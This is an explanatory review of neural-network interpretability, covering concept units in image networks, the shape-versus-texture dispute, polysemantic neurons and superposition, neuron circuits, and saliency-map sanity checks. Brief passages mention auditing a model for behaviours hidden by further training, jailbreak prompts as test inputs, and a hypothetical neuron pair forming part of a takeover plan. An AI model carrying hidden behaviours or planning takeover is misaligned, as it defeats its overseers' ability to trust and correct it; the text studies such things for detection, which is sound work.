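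So training lines up some concepts with individual units, but the network's accuracy doesn't seem to depend on this alignment. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers on the rotated activations, accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained them without the rotation. Adding batch normalisation, a rescaling step that many later networks use, also greatly reduced the number of detectors while slightly raising accuracy. The number of labelled units therefore doesn't reliably show how much a layer contributes to the task.

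Bau and colleagues (2020) tested whether VGG-16 uses its labelled units by removing units from its last convolutional layer, which they did by setting the units' outputs to zero. They measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The four units whose individual removal reduced accuracy the most matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%. When they kept only those 20 of the layer's 512 units, accuracy was 77.7%.

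The researchers picked these units because removing them causes damage, so some damage was bound to follow, although they ranked the units on one set of images and measured the effect on another. It is more informative that the important units respond to things you would expect at a ski resort. This supports the claim that the network's output depends on recognisable features, but it doesn't explain how the tree unit recognises a tree.

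### How many object parts have a unit

Another group of researchers started with object parts instead of units. They tested whether units in AlexNet could find each of 105 parts, such as bicycle wheels, horses' ears and people's feet, from 16 kinds of object. The setup made the parts much easier to find. The network had extra training in locating objects, and the researchers tested it on images from that training, showing it only the area around the object. They also trained a correction that adjusted each unit's highlighted area to the size and position of the part, and searched for the best combination of units for each part.

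Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts passed. A part passed if a combination detected it with an average precision of at least 30%. Average precision falls when a detector misses parts or responds to other things. Bicycle wheels scored 64% and people's feet 3%. Larger parts and parts that were important for recognising the object generally did better.

The researchers then repeated the exercise by showing annotators, for each unit, only the ten images of each kind of object that activated it most strongly. In this version, 59 of the 105 parts appeared to have a unit that responded to them. The researchers explained that the stricter test found fewer because it covers every image, counts false alarms and requires accurate positions. This is direct evidence that looking only at the strongest responses makes units seem more selective than they are.

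For a typical kind of object, the annotators matched about 7% of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer to a part of the object, and couldn't match most of the others to anything they could name. One unit responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. However, among the nine or so units that mattered most for recognising a given kind of object, about 40% matched a part. Parts therefore play a real role in this network, but a much smaller one than looking only at its clearest units would suggest.

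### Whole objects or local pieces

A late unit can respond reliably to dogs without representing a whole dog. One test is to rearrange an object's pieces while leaving each piece intact. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) did this with AlexNet and VGG-19 in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. When they disrupted the overall shape of objects but kept local features, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks' answers stayed the same. When they kept the overall shape but made small changes to the contour, people had no difficulty, but the networks could no longer identify the objects.

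In another experiment, Baker and colleagues filled the silhouettes of 40 objects with the surface of something else, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five of them and the texture for four, so neither cue worked well alone. The network gave the correct shape an average probability of 17.9% for manufactured objects and 1.8% for animals.

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. The three networks they tested named objects from plain silhouettes far more often than chance, though less often than people did. Using nine invented shapes, they also measured how closely each layer's responses matched the shapes' pixel overlap and people's judgements of similarity, which grouped the shapes as spiky, smooth or cube-like.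 The match with people's judgements grew gradually through the layers, while the match with pixel overlap dropped sharply near the top.

These results are compatible with those of Baker and colleagues. A network could classify many silhouettes from short stretches of contour, such as the curve of a handle, without representing how those stretches fit together. Spikiness is also a property of short stretches of contour, so a growing sensitivity to it doesn't show that the upper layers represent whole shapes.

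Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge designed a family of image networks, called BagNets, in which each hidden unit receives input from only a small patch of the image. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports their accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A BagNet identifies 61% of the photographs correctly with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and 41% with patches of only 9 by 9 pixels. High accuracy on photographs is therefore weak evidence that a network combines parts into whole objects.

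### The dispute over texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the best-known challenge to the textbook story in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used a program that redraws one picture in the style of another to give a cat the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. Across many images with conflicting shape and texture, the networks favoured texture, while people favoured shape. The same ResNet-50 design learned to favour shape when trained on images with altered textures, so the architecture did not make the preference for texture inevitable.

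Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that in the redrawn images the new texture covers the background as well as the object, and that the "texture" often contains recognisable bits of shape. Human participants in the original experiment chose their answers from icons showing outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. More fundamentally, a network might prefer texture when the two cues conflict, yet rely mostly on shape in ordinary photographs, where they agree.

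Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time. In one test they cut photographs into square tiles and shuffled the tiles, which disrupts shape but keeps texture. In others they smoothed away fine surface detail or removed colour. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each network kept, along with results for people.

| | 3×3 tiles shuffled | 6×6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
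|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The 28% figure seems too low for a network that relies mainly on texture, since shuffling small tiles leaves patches of fur or elephant skin intact. But the results don't support the idea that late layers represent whole objects. The same network kept 83% of its accuracy when the researchers rearranged nine large tiles, so it seems to depend on pieces of intermediate size, which Burgert and colleagues call local shape. People also did well with nine shuffled tiles, so this is a weak test of reliance on whole-object shape. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with particular confidence, so they may be unusually easy to recognise from a few pieces.

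The balance also depends on what the network classifies. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found further faults with the redrawn images in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Many of the images are hard to recognise. When standard convolutional networks could choose among all their usual classes, they identified the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The usual score doesn't reflect this because it counts only answers that match one of the two cues, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from clearer images that each isolate one cue. A ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old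 test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference.

*The Shape of Events* (2026) still uses the redrawn images but, following Burgert and colleagues, describes its finding as a shift in preference towards shape, not as proof that its network relies less on texture.

### Newer and larger models

Doshi and colleagues tested models without making shape and texture conflict. They generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged one way to form, for example, a wolf and another way to form an elephant. A model scores a point only if it recognises both pictures. Because the pieces are identical, it has to use their arrangement. With nine possible animals and objects, guessing gives a score of about 1%.

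The BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, and a ResNet-50 scored 17%. The best models were transformers trained either to match images with text or to learn from images without labels, and they came close to human performance. Accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted these scores poorly. Two transformers of the same size had ImageNet accuracies of 76% and 75%, but the one trained only on class labels scored 24% on the rearranged pictures, while the one trained with text scored 78%. Training on altered textures had greatly increased the preference for shape on the older test but made little difference on this one.

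Doshi and colleagues then looked for the layer at which arrangement starts to matter. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer that scored 78%, early layers gave similar activations to pictures made of the same pieces, even if one showed a wolf and the other an elephant. Just past the middle of the network, the activations for two wolves made of different pieces became more similar. By the last layers, sharing the same pieces made no difference to how similar the activations were. In the ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces remained the most similar through the final layer.

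They also limited which image patches could exchange information through attention in DINOv2, another high-scoring transformer. When each patch could attend only to patches one or two steps away, performance collapsed, especially when the limit applied to the middle layers. Blocking those nearby patches and leaving the distant ones had little effect. This is some of the best evidence that an image network goes from local pieces to whole objects as depth increases. But it comes from recent transformers. ResNet-50, a convolutional network much closer to those that inspired the textbook story, showed no such transition.

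### Comparisons with the visual brain

Studies of the brain also lend the layer-by-layer story some support. In primates, visual signals pass through a series of areas, starting with V1, where many cells respond to edges, and continuing through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, where many cells respond to complex objects. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) found that the top layer of an image network best predicted activity in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, and a middle layer best predicted activity in V4. Güçlü and van Gerven (2015) found a similar progression using human brain scans in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations across the Ventral Stream*.

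A layer can predict a brain area's activity without performing the same function, since the two may vary together across the images used. Sexton and Love (2022) devised a stricter test in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*. They translated brain activity into activations for a given layer, inserted these into the network, and checked whether the remaining layers could identify the object. Every visual area they tested, including the early ones, worked best when connected to a late layer. They suggest that feedback in the brain carries information about objects to early areas, which a purely feedforward network cannot do.

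St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain scans in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*. A network with one shared series of layers developed a hierarchy matching the order of areas V1 to V4, but a network with a separate branch for each area predicted brain activity accurately without developing that hierarchy. A match between layers and brain areas is therefore not good evidence that the hierarchy is necessary, and it doesn't show which weights do what.

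### Which claims this evidence reaches

Some individual units stand for recognisable concepts, and the rotation test makes it unlikely that this is just a product of generous labelling. But the parts study found that most units have no clear label, and that the labels people give are often too neat. The evidence that abstraction rises with depth is stronger, if "abstraction" means a shift from colours and textures towards things that help to identify objects. This evidence doesn't extend to whole objects in every network. The removal experiments show that at least one network's answers depend on units with recognisable labels.

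None of these experiments establishes that later features are built from earlier ones in the way the layer-by-layer story describes. The shift from pieces to wholes is clear in EVA-CLIP, but nobody in this line of work has traced how features for a wolf's ears and muzzle combine into a feature for a wolf. Researchers have done this kind of tracing for some simpler units that detect curves.

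## Whether single neurons stand for single concepts

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, as the AlexNet unit for wheels, legs and paws did. For several years, much of the field believed that most neurons in language models were polysemantic. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and other researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata had helped build the case for the earlier view.

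The dispute that followed mixes up three questions, and answering yes to one doesn't settle the others. The questions are whether someone can give a neuron a short name, whether that name predicts what the neuron does, and whether naming every neuron would explain what the network computes.

### The case against neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image network InceptionV1, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In* (2020). They also showed a car detector whose signal seemed to spread across neurons that otherwise detected dogs. Cammarata recalls that they thought the network was storing the car signal in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

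In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early transformer language model. The sentences that most activated a neuron could share an obvious theme in one collection of text and a quite different theme in another. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this among the findings that turned researchers away from neurons.

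Two projects in 2023 then reported very low scores. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Cammarata and others used GPT-4 to write short explanations for the 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activations.

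### How five features fit into two dimensions

The leading explanation for these results was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found that tiny networks can learn to do this. Some of their networks stored five features in two dimensions by arranging them in a regular pentagon.

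To see how this can work, take five arrows of length 1 in a plane, v₁ to v₅, each 72 degrees from the next. The network stores the feature values x₁ to x₅ by adding up the arrows:

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + x₄v₄ + x₅v₅

The result h is only two numbers. The network reads feature i back by taking the dot product of vᵢ and h. The dot product of two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so each arrow has a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 with each of the other two.

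If only feature 1 is on, with the value 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. They should be 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. A ReLU removes the two large errors because they are negative. A negative bias removes the two small ones:

x̂ᵢ = ReLU(vᵢ · h − 0.31)

The readings are now 0.69, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and multiplying by 1.45 brings the first back to 1. But the network can no longer detect a feature whose value is below 0.31.

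The scheme can fail when two features are on together. If they are neighbours, such as features 1 and 2, only those two are active in the output. But if features 1 and 3 are on, the dot products for features 1 to 5 are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, and only feature 2 is left after the bias and the ReLU. The output omits both features that were on and includes one that was off.

This is why superposition needs features to be sparse, meaning rarely on. If each of the five is on 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together in only 2.3% of inputs. If each is on half the time, this happens in 81% of inputs. The network could avoid overlaps by storing two features on separate axes and dropping the other three, but at 5% it would then miss at least one active feature in 14% of inputs. For rare features, the pentagon is clearly better. Large networks have far more room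 for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Suppose the two dimensions are two neurons. The neuron along v₁ has the value 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. Someone recording its activations would see it respond to several features, which might have no concept in common. The network could have learned a different order of the same features around the pentagon and done about as well. If real networks work like this, looking for a neuron's meaning is mostly a waste of time.

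### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer with more features than neurons must have some neurons that respond to more than one feature. The reverse doesn't follow, as a layer with two features and two neurons shows:

a = f₁ + f₂

b = f₁ − f₂

Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Half the sum of a and b gives f₁, and half the difference gives f₂. Bau and colleagues did the same thing on a larger scale when they applied a random rotation to AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotation destroyed most of the matches between units and concepts without adding any features.

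A neuron can also look polysemantic because the investigator hasn't noticed what its inputs have in common. For example, the AlexNet unit that responds to wheels, legs and paws might detect the parts that objects stand on. Polysemanticity is therefore an observation about how a neuron appears to people, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause.

### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

Cammarata looked again at the images that most activate the cat-and-car neuron for one thing they might all show. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he says it was obvious almost at once that the answer was a V shape. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have one. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the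 Researcher*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables also activate the neuron and that a dobermann's face does not.

These extra cases are better evidence than the new label alone, since "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect flames or pool tables. They don't show that a V shape is enough to activate the neuron. If it is, a plain V drawn in any material, or a slice of pizza, should activate the neuron about as strongly as a cat's face does. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is their common feature, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

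Cammarata also withdrew his earlier reading of the car detector and the dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron decodes that combination as a car, so the network wasn't storing anything there. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This removes the field's main example of superposition in a real image network, but it doesn't rule superposition out.

Cammarata's other evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, and he blames the architecture, which made the later layers learn badly. He applied ordinary improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn, and kept the network's size and training data the same. In the new network, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them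 easy to interpret at every size. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

That last result doesn't fit well with superposition, which predicts that a network with too few neurons will use the same neurons for features that rarely occur together. But some changes that help training make neurons harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation greatly reduced the number of concept detectors in AlexNet. Training a cleaner network also shows only that messy late layers are avoidable, not what the messy neurons in the original network were doing.

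Cammarata's answer is that a neuron starts responding to related things as it trains, then to things related to those, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. One language-model neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, the deep layers were again hard to interpret, but the least legible neurons he could find had extended to related subjects in the same way.

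The two explanations predict different results when researchers train the same architecture several times from different random weights. If a network groups things only because they rarely occur together, many groupings are about equally good, so the runs should often disagree. Similar groupings should recur across runs if a neuron first responds to one subject and then comes to respond to related ones.

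### How many neurons have one main job

The estimate that attracted most attention concerns Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. To see what it counts, one needs to know that most current language models use a gated version of the MLP block. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, and multiplies what they return:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here h is the residual stream at one position, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate, and when it is open, the activation a can be strongly positive or negative, depending on the sign of u · h. A neuron's two "poles" are its positive and negative activations.

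Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B (each neuron's positive and negative ends, counted separately) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The share of whole neurons with one job could be lower, because a neuron that responds to unrelated subjects at its two ends would count as two poles with one job each.

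He calls the audits preliminary. The result depends on how many weak activations are included, since these tend to bring in related things. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic responds to other voyages and to steam engines. The result also depends on what counts as one thing, for example whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations. He treats any single cleanliness score as a rough guide rather than a precise measurement.

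This 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 come from different models and different tests, so the difference shouldn't be read as progress, a complaint thezvi also makes. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL both times. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. Even in this comparison, the standard has changed. In 2023, an explanation had to predict how strongly the neuron would fire. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test, because its weaker activations follow some other pattern or because the explanation is too vague to give numbers.

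Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, says Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture". The "do it yourself" neuron shows why people disagree, because each step from "iy" to that meaning is reasonable, but enough reasonable steps can connect almost anything.

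As a control, researchers could mix half the strongest examples from one neuron with half from another and give them to the labellers without telling them the sets are mixed. If the labellers often found one main job for these mixed sets, the 90% figure would be too high. The same test would show whether labellers can find an answer like "V shape" for any pair of objects.

### Whether a name predicts what the neuron does

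Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues, including Cammarata, followed the essay with more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

Tigges and colleagues first tried to count a neuron's functions by what it does in the network instead of by the subject of the text. They traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar patterns of connection into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than its others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The remaining neurons had a few modes each, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely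 polysemantic.

They also compared the neurons with a baseline of random directions. A low count of modes is evidence for neurons only if these arbitrary mixtures of neurons have more. This comparison is the language-model counterpart of the rotation test in AlexNet.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues gave the descriptions to another model, the judge, and tested them in several ways.

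The judge could tell passages where a neuron would fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easier than it sounds because random text is mostly about something else, so a label as broad as "American places" might do nearly as well as "Colorado". The figure is also easy to overrate when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time on passages of both kinds, the neuron would fire strongly in only about one in six of the passages the judge picks out.

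In a harder test, the judge had to simulate the neuron token by token. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and Tigges and colleagues repaired 73% of the repairable damage by substituting the simulated values. This test measures whether the description captures what the rest of the network uses, which comparing simulated and real activations doesn't. It applies to strong activations, though, and explaining a whole computation would require replacing many neurons at once, with errors that might add up.

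The judge could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This tests predictions about new inputs, but only at the top of a neuron's range. Geirhos and colleagues proved for image units that knowing a unit's extremes doesn't determine what it does in between.

Tigges and colleagues address this last worry with their finding that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range of values, ranked by how often each occurs. If that holds generally, a description that fails on middling activations misses fairly little of the neuron's influence. The finding also weakens a criticism of the older image work, where nobody had measured how much the weaker activations mattered.

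*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want to understand models largely to anticipate their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of documents behind these results matters a great deal. The post proposes trying gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would.

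The BERT illusion is a good reason to check whether a neuron's meaning holds across texts, since the neurons there seemed to stand for single concepts until researchers changed the collection of sentences. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, requires a basic unit to account accurately for a model's internal activity and to stay clear when the text changes. Neither neurons nor learned features fully met both conditions, and the paper proposes other units for Gemma and Llama models.

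### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most labels describe the inputs that activate a neuron, but a neuron can also be described by what it contributes once active. A neuron in an MLP block adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, a method that translates directions in the stream into words.

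A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows the difference between judging a neuron by its inputs and judging it by its effect. It is active for a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of a Gospel (John), so its inputs make it look highly polysemantic. In both cases, though, it adds "John". An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

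In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This answers an old worry that each layer might use its own code, so that a name given to a neuron's output at layer 10 would not help interpret layer 20.

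The 1% figure is hard to compare with the 90%. It counts concepts in what a neuron adds on a given occasion, so a neuron with a dozen unrelated triggers can still count as standing for one concept. It probably also favours concepts that have a word, because the lens works through the model's vocabulary. These limits may be acceptable to someone who only wants to know how a neuron affects the answer. Predicting when the "John" neuron will fire also requires knowing its triggers, and it apparently has several.

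Names of this quality already have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training.

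### From named neurons to an explained computation

Naming every neuron correctly would still not explain what a network computes, because that also depends on the weights. The sum network for exclusive-or outputs the value of its first hidden neuron minus twice the value of its second. If the second value were subtracted only once, the network would compute "at least one input is on" instead, even though its hidden neurons and their names would be the same.

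Researchers therefore also need to find out how neurons work together. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a method for tracing circuits, the subsets of components that carry out a behaviour, with neurons as the components. They found that these circuits can be as small as circuits made of features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned features. Many researchers had assumed that neurons were unsuitable and that they had to train a sparse autoencoder first. It helped to use the neurons' activations inside the MLP block instead of the block's output, which mixes their contributions.

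About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. In another task, the model had to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Small sets of neurons stood for single steps, such as finding the state, and changing them changed the answer. This is closer to an explanation than any list of neuron labels, because it describes how the neurons affect each other and the interventions test that description. But both tasks are narrow, and a neuron that matters for agreement may do something else in other tasks.

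Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations at every step on ordinary text, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to stay within the same 2.9% increase. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number rose because the larger models have so many more neurons.

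| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The model that Tigges and colleagues used also looks less sparse when the count includes the one expert they left untouched, a shared expert that is active on every token. The model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together and keeps the strongest.

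inneratom-ai raises a further doubt about mixture-of-experts models. Their neurons seem unusually selective, but the router has already sorted the tokens before the neurons receive them. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. That check has not yet covered the model in question, whose router pays much less attention to which token it is handling.

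None of this contradicts the claim that each neuron has one job. A study by inneratom-ai that tests the 90% directly is still to come. The large number of neurons does weaken the hope that understanding each one will add up to understanding the whole network. There are about 41 billion pairs among 286,000 neurons, and any pair might do something together that neither neuron's name suggests. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. He worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that their understanding is complete.

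Cammarata expects size to help, because each neuron whose role people understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as filled-in answers do in a crossword. The small circuits are encouraging on this point. But even understanding every neuron would cover only the MLP blocks, because attention heads have no neurons of this kind.

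## What input-attribution maps say about a network's parameters

Another family of methods, called feature attribution, scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, for its contribution to one of the network's outputs, without interpreting the hidden neurons. Plotted over the photograph, the scores form a heat map, often called a saliency map. If a network labels an X-ray as diseased and the map is brightest over a watermark, a doctor has reason to distrust the label. These maps are popular partly because people can read them without a theory of the hidden layers. For the same reason, it isn't obvious that the maps reveal anything about those layers.

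### Four ways to score an input

Gradient saliency is the simplest method. It scores each input xᵢ by the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ of the output F, which answers a very local question: if this pixel became slightly brighter, how fast would the output change? Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this can go wrong with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

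f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

To fix this, they proposed integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline x′ that stands for an absent input, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance that each input has moved:

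IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For f at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from baseline to input and 0 on the second. The average is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Integrated gradients therefore divides the change in output from the baseline among the inputs.

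Shapley-value methods, such as SHAP, divide the same kind of total differently. They switch the inputs from baseline to actual values one at a time, record how much the output changes at each switch, and average each input's changes over all orders. The result can differ from that of integrated gradients. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while the Shapley method gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

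Software computes gradients by backpropagation, which passes derivatives back through the network one layer at a time. Modified backpropagation methods change the rules for this pass. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures, though it is hard to say exactly which question those pictures answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is meant to show which inputs supplied the evidence for an output. It treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it. One common version counts only positive contributions:

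Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢⱼ⁺ is its weight to neuron j in the next layer, or 0 if that weight is negative.

### One map for two mechanisms

The two exclusive-or networks show how little we can learn from a map. On the input (1, 1), both output 0. Changing either input to 0 changes the output to 1, so the output depends strongly on both. But with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0 in both networks. In the sum network, the gradient with respect to each input is 1 on the first half of the line from the baseline to (1, 1) and −1 on the second half, so the two halves cancel. In the difference network, the whole line lies on the kink where the inputs are equal, and the gradient there is 0 if we take the derivative of ReLU at zero to be 0, as most software does.

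Shapley values are also 0, because switching on an input raises the output by 1 if it is switched on first and lowers it by 1 if it is switched on second. Any complete method that treats the two inputs alike must give this answer, since the attributions must sum to 0. The map therefore doesn't show that the output depends strongly on the inputs, and it is the same whether the network counts its inputs or compares them.

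The plain gradient does differ at this point. It is −1 for each input in the sum network and 0 in the difference network, because the two networks compute different functions away from the four inputs that define the task. Networks that compute the same function everywhere have the same gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and argue that every attribution method should have it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that it requires attributions not to depend on any details of how a network is built.

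That is sensible if you want to know which pixels matter. It also means that the map can't contain any information about the hidden layers that someone couldn't get, in principle, by running the network on more inputs. A network that assembled faces from eyes and noses would have exactly the same maps as one that computed the same function some other way. (Attribution graphs avoid this limit by scoring features inside the network instead of pixels.)

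LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, are not implementation-invariant, so their maps could depend on how the layers compute the output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a fault, but it might have helped in studying hidden layers if the maps had turned out to depend on all of them.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image network, Inception v3, with random values one block at a time, working from the output down to the input in 17 steps and recomputing the maps after each step. They also randomised single layers on their own, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes.

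The gradient maps changed substantially, as did those of Grad-CAM, which combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer according to the gradient of the class score. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing program that uses no neural network.

In the integrated gradients map of a bird, the outline stayed visible after several blocks had lost their learned weights, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were scrambled almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies by the input, so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of 0 whatever the weights are.

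In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence. A viewer could easily take the resulting map for a sensible explanation.

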